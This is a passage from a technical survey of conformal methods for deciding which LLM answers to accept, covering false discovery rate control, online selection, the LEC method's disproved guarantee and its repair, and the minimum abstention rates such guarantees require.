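| 7 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.71 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 21 | 0.22 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.30 | 28 | 0.29 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k within its limit is 5, so the system accepts the top five answers. These include the answers in rows 1 and 3, because only the largest qualifying k matters.

Gui and colleagues show that this amounts to a single cut-off on the correctness score. It is the most lenient cut-off at which the estimated wrong share,

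m/(n + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers at or above the cut-off) / (new answers at or above the cut-off),

is at most α. At 0.91 the estimate is 10/100 × 5/5 = 10%. At 0.86 it would be 10/100 × 8/6, or 13%. The true wrong share of these five answers could be 0%, 20% or more, and the guarantee covers only the average.

The limit of α comes from adding up each answer's expected contribution to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When the system accepts k answers, each wrong one adds 1/k to that share, and its p-value is at most αk/m. If k were fixed, a given wrong answer would have at most an αk/m chance of being accepted, so its expected contribution would be at most α/m. The total over all m answers would then be at most α.

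In reality, k depends on the p-values, and the p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration data, as *Confidence on the Focal* notes. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds if each new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, conditional on the rest of the batch. Independent draws and sampling without replacement from a fixed bank of questions both meet this condition.

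### A batch of one

With one answer in the batch, the procedure accepts it if p ≤ α. The false discovery rate is then the probability that the answer is both accepted and wrong, so α does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong and the correctness score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With 30 wrong answers among 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the system accepts a new answer if at most nine of those 30 score at least as high. The probability of this is 10/31, so the system accepts about a third of all answers, and 30% of those are wrong. About 10% of all questions get an accepted wrong answer, which is within the limit, but the error rate among accepted answers is three times α.

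*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) notes that the false discovery rate and the accepted-answer error rate converge in large batches. They don't converge if the system often accepts nothing. With the useless score, the same 99 calibration answers and a very large batch, the procedure would accept answers for only about 5% of calibration sets. Those answers would be wrong 30% of the time, but the false discovery rate would be about 1.4%, because calibration sets for which nothing is accepted count as zero.

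Gui and colleagues defend the false discovery rate with an extreme case. If all the model's answers are wrong, every accepted answer is wrong too, so no method that ever accepts an answer can limit the accepted-answer error rate. A method can still limit the false discovery rate by accepting answers rarely.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper bounds on the actual share of wrong answers in a batch, not just on the average share across batches. The bounds apply to all cut-offs at once, so a user can compare several possible selections before choosing one.

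### Results on TriviaQA and CoQA

Gui and colleagues tested conformal alignment with OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and 7,700 CoQA questions. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3. Each batch had 500 answers. The researchers varied the number of questions with known answers from 100 to 2,000, using 20% of them to tune the features, 50% to train the classifier and 30% to calibrate.

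Averaged over 500 runs, the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed within the limit at every level from 5% to 95%. The number of correct answers the system accepted depended heavily on the model. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, it accepted about half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. With loose limits, it accepted every answer, and the share that were wrong levelled off at no more than 25% for LLaMA and about 50% for OPT.

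A simpler rule, tested for comparison, accepts an answer if the model, when asked, gives a probability of at least 1 − α that the answer is right. This rule exceeded the limit on TriviaQA, and on CoQA it did so at every level tested. It also accepted fewer of the right answers, so the model's probabilities were both overconfident and poor at ranking its answers. When the classifier used one feature at a time, measures of word overlap among 20 sampled answers worked best on TriviaQA. Self-evaluation and the number of distinct meanings were among the worst features for OPT.

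About 500 questions with known answers, including 150 for calibration, were enough for good results. With n calibration questions, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so the procedure accepts either at least m/(α(n + 1)) answers from a batch of m or none. If the calibration set is very small, it must therefore accept a large share of the batch or nothing. For a batch of m = 500 and a limit of α = 5%, the minimum is 17 answers with 600 calibration questions, 67 with 150, and 323 with 30.

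The rule for marking answers correct also affects these results. In one run with a cut-off of 0.388, the system gave a correctness score of 0.190 to the answer that Scrabble has two "E" tiles (it has 12) and rejected it. It gave 0.505 to "Kit Kat Klub" as the name of the club in the film *Cabaret* and accepted it. The rule marked "Kit Kat Klub" wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat", although most readers would accept either name.

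### Does the procedure reject too many right answers?

The COIN paper (Wang et al.) argues that conformal alignment is slow for large jobs because it must compare each new answer with the entire calibration set, and that its Benjamini–Hochberg step rejects many correct answers.

The first objection is weak. A program can sort the incorrect calibration answers by score once, after which each p-value takes about ten comparisons for a list of 1,000. Sampling 20 answers to each question takes far more computation. COIN's speed advantage is that it can accept or reject an answer immediately, while the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off depends on the rest of the batch. COIN also needs no classifier, but neither does conformal alignment, whose guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, including semantic entropy with the sign reversed.

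The second objection is doubtful because, given the same score, the Benjamini–Hochberg step is usually more lenient than COIN. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions and 1,000 new ones, and a cut-off accepts 200 answers from each group. At α = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg step allows 19 wrong answers among the 200 calibration answers, while COIN's safety margin allows 12.

COIN's large apparent advantage over conformal alignment may be due largely to how its experiments were scored. The score for keeping right answers is set to zero on any split whose test error rate exceeds α. A method that keeps its average error rate just below α will exceed α in nearly half the splits, so it could keep almost every right answer and still score about 50%. On CommonsenseQA, conformal alignment scored 49% with Qwen2.5-14B at α = 15% and 48% with Vicuna-13B at α = 25%.

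This probably explains much of the gap. Qwen was wrong on only 16.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions, so a system should not have to reject many answers to bring the error rate down to 15%. The reported figures all use the same scoring, so they do not show how many right answers each method kept. They do show that conformal alignment is a poor choice for a user who needs nearly every calibration set to give an error rate below α, which the method does not guarantee.

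### Changing the ranking during screening

Conformal alignment fixes its classifier before using the calibration answers. Adaptive conformal selection (*ACS*; Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the analyst improve the classifier while screening the batch. It mixes the calibration answers and the new ones in one pool. At each step, it removes the least promising answer and estimates what share of the remaining new answers are wrong, using a formula like the one above. It stops when the estimate is at most α and accepts all the new answers still in the pool.

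If the ranking never changes, this gives the same result as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In the batch of ten, the estimate is 13% when six new answers and seven wrong calibration answers remain. Screening stops when the estimate reaches 10%, with five new answers and four wrong calibration answers remaining.

After each removal, the analyst can retrain the classifier on the calibration answers removed so far, or switch to another type of classifier. The analyst can see the features of each remaining answer, but not whether it is a new answer or a wrong calibration answer. A wrong new answer is therefore as likely to be removed next as a wrong calibration answer, so the number of wrong calibration answers left still gives a fair estimate of the number of wrong new answers left.

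Experts can also answer the rejected questions while screening continues, and the classifier can learn from their labels. Gui, Jin and colleagues tested this on CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat and batches of 1,000 answers. The false discovery rate stayed within its limit, and ACS accepted more correct answers than ordinary conformal selection. The gain was largest with 100 labelled questions, and the experts' labels increased it further.

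### Answers that arrive one at a time

A chatbot cannot wait for a full batch, and if it reruns the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure after each question, it may have to withdraw an answer it has already given. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with α = 10%. If the first answer has a p-value of 0.10, the system accepts it. If the second has a p-value of 0.20, neither qualifies in the batch of two, and the system would have to withdraw the first.

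The method gives each question j a weight γⱼ, fixed in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. After each new answer arrives, the method finds the largest k for which at least k answers so far have p-values of at most kαγⱼ, and accepts those answers. New arrivals can raise k but never lower it, so the method never withdraws an accepted answer.

Suppose the ten answers in the table arrive in order, each with a weight of 1/10. The system rejects the first answer on arrival but accepts it with the second. It holds back the third until the fourth arrives, accepts the fifth immediately, and rejects the rest. The final decisions are the same as for the full batch, but some answers are delayed. The delay may suit a recruiter with a waiting list better than someone talking to a chatbot.

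In tests on TriviaQA and CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Liu and colleagues used 400 calibration questions and a stream of 200 new ones. The average wrong share stayed within the chosen limit after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. The guarantee still holds only on average at each point in the stream, so for the first question it limits only the probability that the answer is both accepted and wrong.

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, make every decision final and use later feedback to accept more answers. Each question gets its own p-value limit, and these limits can add up to at most α times the number of answers accepted so far (or α if there are none). With four answers accepted at α = 10%, the maximum total is 0.4, so if past limits add up to 0.3, 0.1 is left for later questions. When feedback confirms that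 an answer was right, that question's limit no longer counts toward the total, because a right answer cannot be a false discovery. Removing a limit of 0.1 would double what is left. The feedback may arrive late or cover only the accepted answers, as when users report mistakes.

For conformal p-values, Lu and colleagues guarantee a marginal false discovery rate, defined as

E[V] / E[max(1, R)],

where V is the number of wrong accepted answers and R is the number of all accepted answers. This is closer to the accepted-answer error rate than the ordinary false discovery rate is. Since E[max(1, R)] = E[R] + P(R = 0), a limit of α on this rate implies

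E[V] / E[R] ≤ α × (1 + P(R = 0) / E[R]).

If the system accepts 50 answers on average and almost always accepts at least one, the upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong is practically α. If it accepts 0.5 answers on average and accepts none 60% of the time, setting α to 10% gives a bound of 22%. The bound applies to accepted answers pooled over many possible calibration sets and streams, so one user's error rate can be higher.

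### Partial credit and grouped questions

Work from 2026 often replaces p-values with e-values, where a large value is evidence that an answer is right. Bai and Jin use e-values for answers that can be partly wrong, such as a radiology report with one incorrect finding. If L is an answer's loss, between 0 and 1, its e-value E must be non-negative, and the expected value of L × E must be at most 1. Bai and Jin construct such e-values from exchangeable calibration data.

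If a system accepts k of m answers, and each accepted answer has an e-value of at least m/(αk), the expected loss per accepted answer is at most α, counting batches with no acceptances as zero. An accepted answer with loss L adds L/k to the average loss. Because 1/k is at most α/m times the answer's e-value, its expected contribution is at most α/m, which sums to at most α over the m answers. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, so the method avoids the problem that shared calibration data cause for p-values. Yu and Liu object that the method does not guarantee a minimum acceptance rate with a finite amount of data. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* also uses e-values, but for selection without an error level fixed in advance.

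Questions about the same document break the ordinary exchangeability assumption. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an online method for questions grouped this way. It assumes that questions are exchangeable within a group, that whole groups are exchangeable with one another, and that the order in which groups appear does not depend on their content. For each new answer, the method computes one e-value from the wrong calibration answers in the same group and another from one randomly chosen wrong answer in each of the other groups. It then takes a weighted average of the two.

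Suppose a document has 19 wrong calibration answers, and the within-group e-value is 20 if the new answer outscores all of them and zero otherwise. A wrong new answer outscores all 19 at most one time in 20, so its expected e-value is at most 1, as required. If the system used only this e-value for a stream of ten equally weighted questions at α = 10%, each accepted answer would need an e-value of at least 100/k, where k is the number of answers accepted. An e-value of 20 meets that threshold only when k is at least 5, so the system could not accept any answers until at least five had each outscored all 19 calibration answers.

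## Does exchangeability alone bound the error rate of accepted answers?

The batch methods need only exchangeable data, but the false discovery rate they limit counts a batch with no accepted answers as zero. COIN limits the error rate at one threshold, but it needs independent data and a confidence parameter δ. In *LEC*, presented at ICML in 2026, Wang and colleagues claim a guarantee that avoids both restrictions. They say that exchangeable data alone is enough to keep the accepted-answer error rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α. LEC performs well in most experiments, but its theorem is false. Wang, again as first author, gave an exact counterexample and proposed a repair in a November 2026 paper with Ye and other colleagues.

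### Turning the ratio into a sum

The accepted-answer error rate is P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted). It is at most α exactly when

P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the average of a score called the linear loss, which is 1 − α for a wrong accepted answer, −α for a right accepted answer, and 0 for a rejected answer. With α = 10%, each wrong accepted answer adds 0.9 and each right one subtracts 0.1, so it takes nine right answers to offset one wrong one.

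LEC uses this loss to choose a threshold:

1. Sort the calibration answers from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest.
2. Add up their linear losses in that order.
3. Set the threshold at the highest score where the running total is at most −1. If the total never gets that low, abstain on every question.

If a threshold accepts m calibration answers and w of them are wrong, the condition is w − αm ≤ −1, or

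(w + 1) / m ≤ α.

LEC therefore compares α with the observed error rate after adding one imaginary mistake, which stands for the new question. This safety margin is much smaller than the one the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. The table compares the two at α = 10%, with δ = 0.05 for the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers LEC needs | Accepted answers Clopper–Pearson needs |
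|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |
| 5 | 60 | 103 |

### LEC's results

Wang and colleagues tested LEC on 10,000 CommonsenseQA questions and 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They calibrated on half the questions and repeated each test over 500 random splits. The next table gives the average share of correct TriviaQA answers that each method kept.

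| Model | Clopper–Pearson, α = 5% | LEC, α = 5% | Clopper–Pearson, α = 10% | LEC, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8% | 27.1% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 48.9% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4% | 71.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 75.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |

The smaller margin explains LEC's lead. If a threshold accepts 2,000 calibration answers at α = 5%, LEC allows 99 of them to be wrong, while the Clopper–Pearson bound allows about 83. The lead disappears at looser limits. At α = 20%, both methods kept every correct answer from all eight models.

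LEC's average error rate stayed below α on both benchmarks, though often only slightly. With OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, it was 4.97% against a limit of 5%. With an average this close to the limit, the error rate probably exceeded 5% in almost half of the splits. This doesn't violate LEC's guarantee, which covers only the average.

### Passing hard questions to a second model

LEC also has a two-model version, a cascade like the one in *Trust or Escalate*. Calibration tries pairs of thresholds and, for each pair, adds up the linear loss of the answers the system would accept. Among the pairs whose total is at most −1, it keeps the one that accepts the most answers.

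Wang and colleagues found that the whole system exceeded the limit when the two models were calibrated separately. This is probably because the second model gets only the questions on which the first was unsure, and a threshold calibrated on all questions is too lenient for these harder ones.

Adding a second model helped more when the first was weaker. At α = 5% on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions. Adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9%, with each model answering about half of the accepted questions. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, adding LLaMA raised the acceptance rate only from 50.7% to 51.0%.

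### Where the proof goes wrong

LEC's proof has to show that the new question's expected linear loss is at most zero. By construction, the calibration answers have a total loss of at most −1 whenever LEC accepts anything. The new answer can add at most 1 − α, so the total for all n + 1 questions is negative. The proof's next step is to equate the new question's expected loss with this total divided by n + 1, on the grounds that the questions are exchangeable.

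Exchangeability alone does not bound the error rate of accepted answers. LEC chooses a threshold that gives a low average loss on the calibration answers, without using the new question, so swapping the new question with a calibration question could change the threshold. The calibration average is therefore too optimistic an estimate of the loss on the new question, just as a model's accuracy on its training questions is too optimistic an estimate of its accuracy on new ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues trace the error in LEC's argument to its use of this average to bound the expected loss on the new question.

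The coverage guarantee for prediction sets also uses a threshold fitted without the new question, so it may seem surprising that its proof works. The reason is that a looser threshold can only make a set larger, and a larger set never turns a hit into a miss. Conformal risk control extends this argument to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Such a loss is called monotone. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof has three steps:

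1. Imagine choosing the least cautious threshold that keeps the mean loss over all n + 1 questions at or below α. This choice treats every question alike, so the new question's expected loss at this threshold is at most α.
2. The real method does not know the new question's loss, so it assumes the worst value, 1. Its threshold is therefore at least as cautious as the imaginary one.
3. A more cautious threshold never increases the loss of any question. The new question's expected loss at the real threshold is therefore also at most α.

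LEC's extra mistake plays the same role as the worst-case value in step 2, but step 3 fails because a more cautious threshold can either lower or raise the linear loss. Rejecting a wrong answer lowers the loss from 1 − α to 0, while rejecting a right one raises it from −α to 0. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* makes the same point about this loss and claims only that its own limit holds as the calibration set grows without bound.

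*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) revisits an example in which conformal risk control can fail badly without monotonicity. A system has one safe setting, which never causes a loss, and m bad settings, each of which causes a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The method tries the bad settings first and takes the first one that passes a test on the calibration data. With p = 20%, a risk limit of α = 10% and 50 calibration questions, a bad setting passes if it causes at most four losses, which has a probability of 1.85%. With ten bad settings, the expected loss is 3.4%, well below the limit. With 100, at least one probably passes by chance, and the expected loss is 16.9%. Neighbouring acceptance thresholds share most of their answers, so a search through them is less likely to select a bad threshold by chance, but it still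 can.

### A counterexample with a useless score

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, whatever its uncertainty score, and the user sets a target error rate of α = 10%. The questions are independent and exchangeable. No threshold keeps the error rate of accepted answers at or below 10%, because 20% of the answers below any threshold are wrong.

LEC will accept answers anyway if the ten calibration answers with the lowest scores are all correct, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. It will also accept answers if at most one of the 20 lowest-scoring answers is wrong, or at most two of the lowest 30, and so on. For a large calibration set, the chance that at least one threshold passes is about 16%.

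Each new answer that LEC accepts has a 20% chance of being wrong, because its correctness is independent of both its score and the calibration data. The error rate among accepted answers is therefore 20%, twice the limit. With the other 84% or so of calibration sets, LEC abstains on every question, but this does not lower the error rate, which counts only accepted answers.

More calibration data does not lower the error rate of accepted answers. With 100 calibration questions, a threshold at the tenth-lowest score accepts about 10% of new questions, and with 10,000 it accepts about 0.1%. Right and wrong accepted answers become rarer in the same proportion, so the error rate stays at 20%.

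The same argument applies to every other method. Any method that ever accepts an answer from this model has an accepted-answer error rate of 20%. To guarantee a lower rate, a method would have to abstain on this model whatever the calibration data looked like. But this model can, with a tiny probability, produce the same calibration data as an excellent model, including 1,000 right answers in a row. A method that never accepts answers from this model must therefore never accept any from the excellent model either. So no method can guarantee an average accepted-answer error rate below 20% for all possible data and still be useful, even if the data are independent.

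This is a stricter version of Gui and colleagues' argument for the false discovery rate, in which all the model's answers are wrong. A useful guarantee has to limit a different quantity, such as the false discovery rate or the accepted-and-wrong probability, rely on the assumption that some threshold is safe, or allow a failure probability δ.

Allowing a small δ makes a large difference because the useless model has only about a 10⁻⁹⁷ chance of giving 1,000 right answers in a row. A guarantee with δ = 5% does not have to cover such flukes. Even 29 right answers in a row, which satisfy the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 10%, have only about a 0.15% chance of occurring with the useless model. The answers accepted after such a fluke would still be wrong 20% of the time.

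### The published counterexample

The example above has no safe threshold, so one might hope that LEC's guarantee holds when safe thresholds exist. Wang, Ye and colleagues show that it does not. In their example, uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score determines whether an answer is right:

| Uncertainty score | Answers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | All right |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | All wrong |
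| 0.20 to 0.60 | All right |
| 0.60 to 1 | All wrong |

With α = 20%, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 are safe. A calibration set of 25 questions can easily lead LEC to choose a threshold above 0.625. Suppose the four bands contain 3, 1, 11 and 10 calibration questions. The first 15 answers then include one mistake. The 16th answer is also wrong, but LEC accepts it because (2 + 1)/16 is below 20%. The resulting threshold is about 0.636 on average, where the true error rate is 21.4%.

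Wang, Ye and colleagues calculated LEC's results exactly by summing over all 3,276 ways 25 questions can fall into the four bands. LEC finds a threshold for 46% of calibration sets and accepts 26.0% of new questions on average. Of the accepted answers, 20.8% are wrong. The published algorithm considers only thresholds equal to a calibration score. Read literally, LEC's formula lets the threshold rise until it reaches the next calibration score, which raises the error rate to 25.0%.

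An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and the researchers found this case after examining 33 combinations of distribution and calibration-set size. The example proves the theorem false but doesn't show how large the excess usually is.

### SCOPE uses the same rule

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies LEC's rule to language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. Its uncertainty score corrects for a judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first. The method shows the judge the pair in both orders, averages the two probabilities the judge gives each response, and calculates the entropy of the averages. If a judge prefers response A with a probability of 90% in one order and 50% in the other, the average is 70% and the entropy is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69.

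SCOPE sets its threshold by requiring a total linear loss of at most −1, a condition it credits to LEC. It claims that exchangeability is enough for the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues explain that the −1 covers the worst possible loss on the new pair. This explains why the total over n + 1 pairs is negative, but not why the new pair's expected loss would equal the average. The counterexamples apply to the rule itself, so they also refute SCOPE's theorem. For example, a judge that is wrong 20% of the time regardless of its entropy would break a 10% error limit.

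SCOPE's experiments used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, four judges and 1,000 random splits. At α = 10%, the average error rate was still between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. SCOPE also accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler method that applied a threshold with no safety margin to the judge's raw probability. With the same score, removing the margin could only increase the number of accepted verdicts, so SCOPE's advantage must come from its better uncertainty score.

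### Why the excess matters most when few answers are accepted

Angelopoulos explains when a rule like LEC's is nearly safe by comparing a threshold fitted to the n calibration questions with a reference threshold fitted to those questions and the new one. If leaving out one question hardly changes the threshold, the new question is almost as well represented as the calibration questions. A method is β-stable if leaving a question out of the fit raises the expected loss on that question by at most β. If a β-stable method's reference threshold has an expected loss of at most α − β, its threshold fitted to n questions has an expected loss of at most α. For monotone losses, β is zero, which gives the usual guarantee of conformal risk control.

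For accepting single answers, Angelopoulos derives

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list when one question is left out. Suppose α = 10%, there are 999 calibration questions, and K averages three. Then β is 2 × 0.9 × 3/1,000, or 0.0054. K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well, because the running error rate crosses α once and then stays above it. If the running error rate hovers around α, one question can move the threshold a long way.

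β bounds the excess in the linear loss, not in the error rate. If the expected linear loss is at most β and the acceptance rate is r, then

accepted-answer error rate ≤ α + β/r,

as Wang, Ye and colleagues point out. With β = 0.0054, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points if the system accepts 60% of questions, but it could be as much as 27 points if the system accepts only 2%.

Angelopoulos's paper omits this division and states that the accuracy of accepted answers is at least 1 − α − β. The useless score is a counterexample. As the calibration set grows, any threshold that passes stays near the start of the list, so K stays small and β shrinks towards zero, but the accepted answers are still wrong 20% of the time. The acceptance rate shrinks as fast as β, so β divided by the acceptance rate does not shrink towards zero, and it accounts for the error that the paper's bound misses.

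Wang, Ye and colleagues ran LEC on three benchmarks with four Qwen models and five values of α, using 100 random splits for each combination. Their results show the same pattern, with the pooled error rate exceeding α in 21 of the 60 combinations, including 13 of the 20 on TriviaQA. The table gives some of the results at α = 5%.

| Benchmark | Model | Acceptance rate | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
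| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 5.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 65.8% | 5.0% |

The error rate exceeded α by the most where LEC accepted the fewest answers. Many of the small excesses may be due to chance, since the 95% interval was entirely above α in only four of the 60 combinations.

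These results look worse than LEC's original ones partly because the two papers measured errors differently. The original experiments estimated a false discovery rate by averaging the fraction of accepted answers that were wrong across splits, counting a split as zero if it had no accepted answers. The later paper divided the total number of wrong accepted answers by the total number of accepted answers, which matches the quantity in LEC's theorem. It also counted a TriviaQA answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer after minor clean-up, while the original experiments accepted any answer with a sentence similarity of at least 0.6. The stricter rule makes it harder to find a large group of answers with few errors.

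Angelopoulos proposes estimating β by resampling the calibration data, then running the method at α − β. In a test on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimate of β was 0.006. The correction raised the accuracy of accepted labels from just below 90% to slightly above it. This correction is a practical safeguard but does not restore LEC's theorem, because the estimate has no proven guarantee for a finite calibration set.

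### Choosing from a fixed list of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating β by considering only thresholds from a list fixed in advance. For m thresholds, n independent calibration questions and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

D falls slowly as the number of calibration questions grows. With 100 thresholds, it is 0.056 for 1,000 questions, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. With 1,000 questions, doubling the thresholds to 200 raises D only from 0.056 to 0.061. The researchers also prove that no bound for this selection rule can shrink faster in all cases.

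A developer can cancel the excess by running the method at α − D, but only if the last threshold on the list is known to have an expected loss of at most α − D. For single answers, abstaining on everything does not meet this condition. Adding α to the linear loss puts it between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, and abstention then has a loss of exactly α. The list must therefore end with a threshold that is safe by a margin:

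acceptance rate × (α − error rate) ≥ D.

With α = 10%, 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration questions, a threshold that accepts 60% of questions would qualify only if at most about 0.6% of its accepted answers were wrong. With 10,000 calibration questions, it could qualify with an error rate of up to about 7%. If the developer leaves the excess in place, the bound must also be divided by the acceptance rate.

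### Starting from a safe threshold

SC-LEC, the repair by Wang, Ye and colleagues, also starts from a threshold known to be safe, called the anchor. The anchor's reserve, η, is its acceptance rate multiplied by the gap between α and its error rate. If an anchor accepts answers to 60% of questions, 5% of those answers are wrong, and α is 20%, then η is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. SC-LEC uses this reserve to allow a limited search beyond the anchor.

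The simpler and less cautious version, SC-D, looks at only the next h calibration answers after the anchor. A new question has at most an h/(n + 1) chance of falling in this extra range. Even if every answer there were wrong, the range would add at most (1 − α)h/(n + 1) to the expected linear loss. The search is therefore safe if

(1 − α)h / (n + 1) ≤ η(1 − q),

where q is an upper bound on the chance that the anchor itself fails on the calibration data. In one CommonsenseQA run with Qwen2.5-32B, α was 20%, n was 2,738 and η was 0.0806. With q close to zero, h could be at most 2,739 × 0.0806/0.8, or 275. SC-D chooses the furthest of these thresholds at which the total linear loss is at most zero. A stricter version, SC-S, uses Angelopoulos's comparison between n and n + 1 questions, and could search only 190 answers in the same run.

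In practice, nobody knows that an anchor is safe, so SC-LEC tests candidates on separate data. It calculates upper bounds on the expected linear loss of up to 20 candidate thresholds, with a total failure probability of δ, and abstains if none passes. The final guarantee assumes independent data. With confidence 1 − δ over the data used to choose and test the anchor, the error rate of accepted answers, averaged over the final calibration sets, is at most α.

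Even this procedure cannot guarantee the average error rate once the failed anchor tests are included. Wang, Ye and colleagues give an example in which α is 20% and 40% of answers are wrong at every score. A test with 20 questions wrongly certifies the anchor if all 20 answers are right, which happens about once in 27,000 tries. The system therefore almost always abstains, but 40% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

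### Is the repaired guarantee worth using?

Wang, Ye and colleagues compared SC-LEC with *Learn then Test*, the confidence-bound approach from 2021. Their version of *Learn then Test* applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to 20 thresholds, with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B at α = 20%, averaged over 100 random splits. SC-D and *Learn then Test* used the same total number of labelled questions.

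| Method | CommonsenseQA: accepted | CommonsenseQA: wrong | TriviaQA: accepted | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEC | 100.0% | 16.0% | 63.8% | 20.2% |
| Anchor alone | 67.3% | 5.4% | 37.2% | 9.9% |
| SC-S | 74.5% | 7.0% | 0% | – |
| SC-D | 77.5% | 7.8% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| *Learn then Test* | 99.9% | 16.0% | 57.7% | 16.9% |

The model was wrong on only 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, so a system with a 20% error limit could have accepted every answer. SC-D still rejected more than a fifth of them. Searching beyond the anchor added about ten answers per 100 questions, and 23.4% of these were wrong. The anchor's reserve offset these errors, so the overall error rate stayed far below the limit.

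Much of this caution comes from the choice of anchor. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the candidate with the largest certified reserve, which is not the one that accepts the most answers. When they instead chose the most lenient candidate that passed the test, SC-D accepted almost every CommonsenseQA answer and 53.2% of the TriviaQA answers. *Learn then Test* still accepted more on TriviaQA.

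At α = 5%, SC-D accepted no TriviaQA answers from any of the four models, and *Learn then Test* accepted at most 0.4%. LEC accepted between 2.6% and 14.5%, including some answers that neither of the other methods could certify, and its error rate exceeded the limit every time.

*Learn then Test* accepted more answers than SC-D in 51 of the 60 combinations and fewer in six, all on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. Its guarantee is also more useful to most developers because it covers the particular threshold they deploy rather than an average over calibration sets. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage over *Learn then Test*. On this evidence, a confidence bound is the better choice for a developer with independent calibration data.

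## What do single-answer guarantees cost, and when do they break?

A confidence bound can certify a threshold only if a safe one exists, and a safe threshold may leave most questions unanswered. The model's overall error rate, μ, and α, which here is the limit on the error rate among accepted answers, determine the minimum share of questions a system must leave unanswered.

### The abstention floor

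Suppose a system answers a share p of all questions. If it respects the limit, its wrong answers make up at most αp of all questions. The model's remaining mistakes must be among the withheld answers, which make up 1 − p of the questions. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the model gets 40% of questions wrong (μ) and the limit on errors among accepted answers is 10% (α), the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) = 0.3/0.9, or one third, of questions. With 900 questions, the model makes 360 mistakes. Given a perfect confidence score, the system would withhold 300 of those mistakes and no correct answers, leaving 600 answers, of which 60 are wrong. If the limit instead applies to the share of all questions whose answers are both accepted and wrong, the minimum abstention rate is slightly lower, at μ − α, or 30%.

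No choice of bound or amount of calibration data can lower this floor. Kotte extends it to answers that earn partial credit. If the loss on each answer is at most M, the floor becomes (μ − α)/(M − α), which is higher than the original floor when M is below 1. Prediction sets have no such floor, although sets of sampled free-text answers are still limited by the sampling ceiling.

Filtering answers by a real score also withholds some correct ones. If g is the share of withheld answers that are wrong, the same calculation gives a required abstention rate of (μ − α)/(g − α). The table uses μ = 40% and α = 10%.

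| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | Abstention needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 100% |

In the last row, the score is no better than withholding answers at random, so the system can never answer.

On Mariya's medical questions, Qwen had to abstain far more often than the floor. It got 43.9% of the English questions wrong, so the floor for a 10% error limit is 38% abstention. The error rate among the answers it gave fell below 10% only when it abstained on about 80% of the questions, and just over half of the withheld answers were wrong. In Arabic the floor is 52%, but more than a third of the answers it gave were still wrong at 80% abstention.

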